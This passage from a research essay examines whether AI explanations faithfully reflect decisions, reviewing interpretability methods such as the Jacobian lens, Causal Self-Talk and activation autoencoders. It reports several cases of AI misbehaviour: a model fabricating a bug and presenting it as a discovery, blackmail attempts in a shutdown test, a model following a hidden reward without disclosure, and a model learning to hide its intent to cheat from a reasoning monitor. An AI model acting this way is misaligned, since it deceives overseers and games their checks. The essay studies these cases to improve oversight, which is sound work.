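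The objection applies more fully to a test in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026). The tester edits a model's explanation to support a different answer, then gives the edited version to the model in a new session with the original question. If the model switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. But this shows only that the model follows an explanation in its input. A model that agreed with everything it read would get a perfect score, even if it had made up all its original explanations after answering.

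Another measure in the same paper labels the highest-scoring quarter of explanations in each set of questions as faithful. The paper presents this label as relative, and it must be, because about 25% of explanations would get it no matter how truthful the model was.

Lanham and colleagues make similar edits, but theirs support a stronger conclusion because they change text that was already in the model's input when it first answered. Editing an explanation can test whether it caused the answer if the explanation came first, but otherwise tests only how easily the model is swayed.

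### A representation for both reasoning and report

The addition example suggests that a model's reports and its calculations use different parts of the network. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations used in both, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They borrowed the workspace idea from a theory of how the brain makes information widely available. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say the research was still changing while they discussed it with the team, partly in response to their questions.

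A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, h. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in that list would affect the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. For layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here t is a position in the text, t′ is the same position or a later one, and the average is over many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the model's current activations, then applying the model's usual output step, gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the current activations would tend to make the model produce, now or later, in an average context.

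The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. Each word corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, and the J-space is the part of the activity that a few of these directions can reproduce. It typically holds about 25 active words at a time and accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activity.

They first asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model wrote that word. When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby and left everything else unchanged, the model named rugby. This result is mainly a check on the method, because the lens finds directions that affect what the model says.

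More surprisingly, the same directions also affected reasoning the model never put into words. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

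The researchers found that swapping the animal worked at earlier layers than swapping the number, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for "ant" simply contained some of the direction for "6".

The researchers also tested whether the J-space mattered more than other activity related to the same concept. They used another method to record the activity for an unspoken concept, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up only about 10% to 15% of the recorded variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and this fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed. For questions like these, the model seems to reason with representations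 it can also report.

### Actions that bypass the reportable part

Other tasks depended much less on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
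| Continue the passage | Writes Spanish | Writes Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted changes language | Yes | Yes |

The model reported that the passage was in French but kept writing Spanish. If someone had asked why it chose Spanish words, its reply would have come from a different representation than the one that chose them.

The same thing happened with line lengths. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no character counts appeared in the J-space. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and the counts did appear. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't change the line breaks. So if the model said "I ended the line because it had reached 46 characters", it could be right about the length, but the count that produced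 this statement would have had no effect on where the line ended.

One network can therefore contain both designs. It can report an intermediate conclusion from the representation it reasons with, and report on a routine action from one it didn't use to choose that action. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space, so a listener usually can't tell which kind of report she hears.

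Even when an action depended on the J-space, a later explanation has to recover what the J-space contained at the time. There is some evidence that a model can do this. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, inserted the direction for a word such as "lightning" while it read their message, and then asked what it had detected. It named the right word in 54% of trials. That fell to 9% when they disabled a small group of components that carry J-space contents from one position in the text to another. But the experiment tested only whether the model could report that a concept was present, which is easier than reporting that the concept caused an action.

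Another experiment used questions on which the model had a clear preference, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap, and began its answer with the option it had rejected. The model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. When its answer began with a factual error instead, it argued for the error only 3% of the time. People in the photograph experiment similarly gave reasons for choosing faces they had rejected. In the model's case, though, the lens showed "BUT" right after the imposed choice, a sign of conflict that never appeared in its argument.

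The lens can also reveal concepts behind an agent's actions that its text omits. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to find a bug in some code and failed, it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the lens before anything similar appeared in the model's text. This is a useful lead, but showing that the concept caused the action requires changing its representation and checking that the action changes too.

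The researchers checked this in a test where an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them its reasoning included a statement that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", that share fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs.

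Those 13 runs show that recognising the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour, as its reasoning had suggested. But in the other 167 runs, the model held back even with those directions removed, often reasoning that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation, so "this is a test" was only part of the explanation.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens captures the model's workspace only approximately. It misses concepts with no single-token name, some of its readings make no sense, and a well-practised form of misbehaviour might not pass through the J-space. The lens also gives a list of words without the relations between them. If a language model controlled the firefighter, "order", "victim" and "basement" might all appear as he went down the stairs, but the list would not show whether he went because of the order or because of the victim.

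## Making the explanation part of the decision

The Jacobian lens reads concepts that a language model happened to develop. A designer can instead give an agent a readable account of its beliefs or options and require the agent to use that account when it acts. BDI agents work this way, but programmers have to write their plans by hand. Several researchers have tried to get the same result with agents that learn.

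### An agent that leaves itself messages

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, set five requirements for a model that explains an AI system:

- **Grounded:** it uses terms that people understand.
- **Flexible:** it can take different forms, such as categories or sentences.
- **Minimally interfering:** it has little effect on the system's training and performance.
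- **Scalable:** it works for a network of any size.
- **Faithful:** it describes the system accurately. Ideally, someone can check this by changing the description and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes to match.

Existing methods meet some of these requirements but not others. A network's internal numbers are perfectly faithful, but nobody can read them. A decoder is a small network trained to translate those numbers into words. It is easy to add and its output is readable, but, like a belief map, it plays no part in the agent's choices.

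Roy and colleagues tested their solution in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains a duck with one of four made-up names, such as "dax" or "gavagai". The agent starts in the central room with an instruction to collect a particular duck, and it can learn a duck's name only by going into its room and looking at it. It gets a reward for touching the right duck, then returns to the centre for a new instruction. Each time, there is a 10% chance that the names are shuffled. To succeed, the agent has to remember where each duck is and notice when this has changed.

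The agent's memory is a list of numbers that it updates at every step. A decoder reads the memory and writes a message about where the ducks are. The simplest way to let this message affect the agent's decisions is to feed it back to the agent as input at the next step. When Roy and colleagues tried this, the agent made almost no use of the message, because its memory already contained the same information.

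Their method, Causal Self-Talk (CST), makes the agent need the message. At some points in training, the researchers replace the agent's memory with the one it had at the start of the episode, but let it keep its latest message. The agent has now forgotten where the ducks are and can find out only by reading the message or searching again. If m is the memory, z the message, x what the agent currently sees and f the rule for updating the memory, the two cases are:

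Ordinary step: m(t+1) = f(x(t+1), z(t), m(t))

After the replacement: m(t+1) = f(x(t+1), z(t), m(0))

The three variants of CST train the forgetful agent to do different things with the message.

| Variant | What the agent learns to do after losing its memory | How it trains |
|---|---|---|
| CST-RL | Collect as much reward as possible | By acting in the building |
| CST-PD | Choose the actions it would have chosen with its full memory | From recordings |
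| CST-MR | Rebuild the memory it would have had | From recordings |

To test whether the messages affected behaviour, Roy and colleagues replaced them with false ones. They told the agent that the duck it wanted was in a randomly chosen room, then checked whether it went there next. With an ordinary decoder, the message can't affect the agent. When the message was fed back without CST, the agent went to the named room only slightly more often than chance. With all three variants of CST, it went there much more often, at least when the message gave a room for every duck.

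The results were weaker when the message was a sentence about a single duck. CST-RL still had a strong effect and CST-PD a moderate one, but CST-MR either disrupted the agent's learning or failed to make it follow the messages.

When nobody altered the messages, the ordinary decoder's reports matched the agent's next room about as well as the CST agents' reports did. An observer who only compared messages with behaviour would therefore have rated both kinds of report equally faithful.

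Roy and colleagues acknowledge that, to make the agent respond to an altered message in the false-message test, they also had to reset its memory to the start of the episode. The test therefore shows only that the agent follows its message when it has no other information to guide it. In normal use, its memory and its message usually agree, and either might be enough to send it to the right room. This is the same problem as with the delivery robot that had both a low battery and a recall order. To find out whether the agent normally uses its memory or its message, a tester would have to change each while leaving the other intact.

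Roy and colleagues suggest training with more recent memories, so the agent learns to combine a message with what it already remembers. They also note that a full answer to "why did you do that?" might include the agent's goals and plans, whereas their messages cover only its beliefs about the ducks.

### A robot that plans with readable estimates

Another approach is to let a neural network do the seeing and have an explicit calculation make the choice. Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, used this design for a simulated robot that knows its goal's coordinates but not the route. At each point, the robot chooses which unexplored area to try next, such as a room or a corridor. It calculates the expected distance for each option:

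expected distance = D + P × S + (1 − P) × (F + N)

D is the distance to the edge of the unexplored area, P is the probability that the area leads to the goal, and S is the remaining distance if it does. If the area is a dead end, F is the distance the robot wastes exploring it, and N is the expected distance of the best option left. The robot calculates D from its map. A neural network estimates P, S and F from a panoramic image, and the robot picks the option with the lowest total.

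Suppose the robot is choosing between a door and a corridor. The door is 5 metres away, and the network gives it a 90% chance of leading to the goal, which would be 20 metres further. If the door leads nowhere, the robot wastes another 10 metres and then needs 40 more for the corridor route. The door's expected distance is 5 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 + 40) = 28 metres. If the corridor's expected distance is 34 metres, the robot goes through the door.

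To explain this choice, the robot describes what would have changed it. If the corridor stays at 34 metres, the two options are equal when the door's probability is 70%. The robot can answer, "I would have taken the corridor if I had thought the door was less than 70% likely to lead to the goal." This contrastive explanation gives a person who knows the building a specific claim to dispute.

Stein's system finds these changes by adjusting the neural network in small steps until the robot prefers the other option. It reports only the few estimates that matter most, usually four, and uses only those to decide how to adjust the network. But one network produces all the estimates, so adjusting it also shifts the ones the explanation leaves out. If a tester changed only the four reported estimates, the robot might still make its original choice. Stein argues that the explanation is accurate anyway,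 because adjusting the network until those four estimates changed by the reported amounts would change the decision. Because this claim is about modifying the network, it needs a different test from a claim about the estimates in the plan.

### What the readable plan cost

Stein also used the explanation method to train the robot. During training, an "oracle" that can see the whole map picks the best option. The system then takes one step towards explaining why the robot didn't choose it, by adjusting the network to make that option look slightly better. Repeating this over many decisions teaches the robot to navigate. Stein reasons that if the explanations left out important information, a robot trained this way would navigate badly.

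The table shows the average distance over 1,000 test journeys in each environment. The robot without learning assumes that all unexplored space is empty. In the maze, a green path on the floor marks the only route to the goal.

| Robot | Maze | University buildings |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 19.45 | 46.70 |
| Learned estimates, no training by explanation | 19.17 | 44.34 |
| Trained by explanation, all estimates | 14.94 | 43.52 |
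| Trained by explanation, four estimates at a time | 14.94 | 42.46 |

In the university buildings, the best robot travelled 9.1% less than the one without learning. Learning without explanations had already cut travel by 5.1%, so less than half of the improvement came from the new training method.

The maze results make training by explanation look more helpful than it was, because Stein reduced the weight of ordinary training on labelled examples by a factor of 40 for every learned robot. He did this to show the effect of the new method, since he notes that ordinary training is enough to do well in the maze.

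Stein then tested whether individual explanations could correct mistakes. He took the 50 journeys in the university buildings where the robot with learning had done worst compared with the one without. At the start of the longest stretch of bad choices in each journey, the system generated an explanation of why the robot hadn't followed the oracle, and the robot kept the adjusted network for the rest of the journey. With four estimates per explanation, this worked in 37 of the 50 journeys and reduced the average distance from 124.24 to 93.77. The robot without learning still did better, averaging 85.05.

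Stein reports that these corrections raised the overall saving from 9.1% to 12.7%. The 12.7% seems to add two percentages with different bases, because the extra 3.6% is a share of the learned robot's distance. The average distances he gives imply about 12.3%. The difference is small, but both figures depend on knowing which journeys had gone worst. They also depend on an oracle choosing the correction, and no person read an explanation and decided whether to accept it.

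Some researchers expect robots to perform worse when their decisions are readable. Roy and colleagues, for example, say that the representations that perform best often differ from the ones that are easiest to explain. Stein's results show that training a robot through its explanations doesn't have to make it worse, and that using fewer estimates at a time may even help. But all his learned robots planned with the same readable quantities, and he didn't compare them with an opaque policy trained on the same task, so his experiments don't show how much performance, if any, was lost by using a readable plan. The plan also starts from numbers produced by an unreadable network, so the robot can report that it gave the door a 90% chance, but not what in the image led to that estimate.

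The numbers may also be misleading. Stein warns that the robot may navigate better if it "cheats" by overestimating some probabilities, so that it doesn't miss a possible route. If the network learned to output 90% for doors that lead to the goal half the time, "I gave the door a 90% chance" would correctly state the number used in the decision, but a listener would think that such doors lead to the goal 90% of the time. MYCIN's 0.4 for steroids and E. coli could mislead doctors in the same way.

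### REFLEX answers from a graph of beliefs

A language model can similarly supply beliefs for a separate program to reason with. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) built a system called REFLEX that answers multiple-choice questions this way.

REFLEX first turns each answer option into a statement. If the question is what happens when you heat ice, one statement is "heating ice will leave a puddle". REFLEX then prompts the language model for reasons that would make each statement true, then for reasons behind those reasons, and so on. It also prompts the model to judge whether each statement is true and whether each set of reasons supports its conclusion, and records the model's confidence in each judgment. The results form a belief graph, which averages more than 350 statements and 80 constraints per question.

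These beliefs often contradict one another. The model answered that heating ice melts it, that melting leaves a puddle, and that these two facts imply that heating ice leaves a puddle. But when asked directly whether heating ice leaves a puddle, it answered no.

A program called a constraint solver removes such contradictions by rejecting the beliefs or rules in which the model has the lowest total confidence. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 that heating melts ice, 0.8 that melting leaves a puddle, 0.9 in the rule that these two beliefs together imply that heating ice leaves a puddle, and 0.4 in its denial of that conclusion. The solver rejects the denial, and REFLEX answers that heating ice will leave a puddle.

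Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of questions. They measured consistency by taking the rules whose premises the system accepted and calculating the share for which it also accepted the conclusion. Consistency rose from 86–88% to about 96%. Accuracy on each set stayed within one percentage point of the language model alone, even though the answers now depended on a readable graph.

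The graph is part of REFLEX's decision representation because the solver uses it to compute the answer. A tester can change a belief in the graph, run the solver again and see whether the answer changes. Readers can also use the graph to see which beliefs caused a mistake. In one case, the model assigned high confidence to the beliefs that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so the solver changed a correct belief about deltas to a false one.

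Kassner and colleagues claim faithfulness only for the system as a whole, and explicitly make no claim about how the language model reasons internally. REFLEX prompts the model for reasons to believe every option, including the wrong ones, so the model may produce reasons it would never have used on its own. The model's "beliefs" are only its answers to yes-or-no questions. The graph faithfully explains why REFLEX chose the puddle, but not why the model answers yes when asked whether heating melts ice.

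Even the faithful part is hard to summarise, because a user won't read 350 statements and several lines of reasoning may support the same answer. In the ice example, the statement about the puddle had a second source of support besides the one about melting. An explanation that gave only one source might describe reasoning that REFLEX didn't need to reach its answer.

### Training a model to report its own computation

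REFLEX leaves its language model unchanged, but other researchers train a model to give better reports about itself. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training models on one-word explanations built to match their own predictions. Measured faithfulness improved in most settings, by between 0.094 and 0.292 points for models with 13 billion parameters. Training the same models on the correct answers often improved it by less than 0.01 or made it worse, so getting better at the task didn't make the models better at explaining themselves.

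In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the results of real interventions as training examples. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions with an added hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict the result.

In another task, the model completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" while they replaced part of its internal activity with activity from the same sentence about Rome. The copy had to predict whether the model's answer would change, and to what. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right.

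| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model predicted in only 8.6% of cases that a hint would change the answer, although about half of the answers did change. Training helped, especially when the explainer started as a copy of the model it was explaining.

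Li and colleagues call this advantage privileged access, but an explainer may not need to be the same model as the one it explains to have it. In a third task, explainers described what activated particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. On full internal states, a copy of that model scored 49.7 and the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 49.3, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 33.8. Similar internal activity seems to matter more than being the same model, as Li and colleagues also suggest.

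Testing the copy's predictions against experiments that someone has run is a strong check. But the original model stays fixed and never reads the copy's reports, so deleting the copy would not change any of its answers. The copy might also predict the effect of a hint by working out how it would answer without one, rather than by inspecting how the original model made its decision.

Li and colleagues suggest that the same training could work in reverse, adjusting a model's behaviour to match its explanation, though they haven't tried it. If a model said that it ignored hints, for example, training would make it ignore them. The explanation would then help shape the model's future decisions, but the training wouldn't make it true of decisions the model had already made.

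### Translating activations into text

A more general method translates a model's internal activity, or activations, into ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to take in another model's activations and a question about them. The oracle is usually a modified copy of the model it examines, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

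An oracle can answer correctly without reading the activations in the way its users hope. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that an oracle's answer can mix information from the activations with prior knowledge. An oracle asked whether a firefighter was looking for a victim might answer yes because firefighters usually are. The proposed remedy is to have one model describe the activations before anyone asks a question, and another model answer from that description, which people can inspect.

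Researchers at Anthropic developed a method that needs no questions or labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a description, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from the description alone. Training reduces the average error:

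error = ‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

If the reconstructor can recover the activation, the description must contain a lot of information about it. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The reconstructor also lets a tester turn an edited description into a change inside the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and calculated how this changed the reconstructed activation. They then made the same change inside the model. About half the time, the model ended the line in "mouse" or "house", though some of the results were odd.

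In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number but the system's instructions revealed a reward for even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference to the model. This increased the share of odd answers more than a random change did. The result is good evidence that the model's representation of the reward affected its choice.

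The description didn't affect that choice until the researchers intervened. In normal use, the verbaliser reads the model's activations but doesn't feed its description back to the model. The description is therefore a separate representation, though a tester can use it to find and change a real cause.

Descriptions can also contain plainly false claims, such as quotations that don't appear in the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in descriptions of neighbouring words. They recommend checking hypotheses with other methods. In one case, Claude reported the answer to a sum as 491 although its calculator tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand, and a separate analysis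 of the network's connections supported this.

Finding out what a model represents is easier than finding out why it acted. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a prompt containing 30 questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether it had caused the mistake. They then asked a judge to determine whether it had, using the description of the model's activations. The judge's performance didn't improve after early training, or with any of their changes to the method. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. Li and colleagues' explainers did much better at a similar task, but they had been trained on the results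 of removing hints.

### What happens when training rewards the explanation

Each of these methods needs some measure of success, and training can improve that measure without making the explanation more faithful. CST-RL, for example, rewards messages that help a forgetful agent find ducks. In that task, the most useful message is also an accurate one, but Roy and colleagues warn that this may not be true elsewhere. Stein's overestimated probabilities are another case where a false report could improve performance.

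Activation descriptions provide more direct evidence. Bazzani and Mossing trained their verbalisers for 500 rounds, and results on all their tests improved during the first 100. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how a model had solved a maths problem or which period it had inferred for a book, even though the reconstructions kept getting better. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaced information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction. In principle, a verbaliser could make good reconstruction possible just by repeating the text the model had read.

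Researchers disagree about whether training also makes the descriptions less truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the writing got worse but the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but added more unsupported details. Chen proposes rewarding a description for how well it fits the whole range of activations it could describe, instead of a single one. In tests on three model families, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

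Bazzani and Mossing tried to reward truth directly by having a language model judge the descriptions, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, since a vague claim is less likely to be wrong. Using it for only the last 50 rounds made the claims more accurate without much harm to results on the other tests, except that the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted. But the judge could check only claims about the text the model had read, so it would not have penalised a false claim about the model's reasons unless the claim also misdescribed the text.

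The danger is greater for a chain of thought, because the text can affect the action. Suppose a grader takes points off whenever a delivery agent's reasoning mentions favouring the customer who complained most. The agent can avoid the penalty by treating customers equally, or by continuing to favour that customer without saying so. A grader that reads only the reasoning gives both the same score.

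In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed something similar in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide its intentions while still cheating at a significant rate, so its reasoning became less informative about its actions.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The 2025 experiment is a good reason for this policy, because a grader that can't see the reasoning can't directly reward the model for making it look good. But the policy doesn't reward truthful reasoning either. The graders score what the model does, so training favours any reasoning that leads to a high score, much as CST-RL favours any message that leads to a duck. Training a model to make its answers look good may also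 affect its reasoning, since the same network writes both.

A developer could measure how much the policy helps by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and letting the graders see the reasoning of only one. The developer could then test both copies by planting hints and editing their reasoning, to see whether hiding the reasoning from the graders had made it more faithful.
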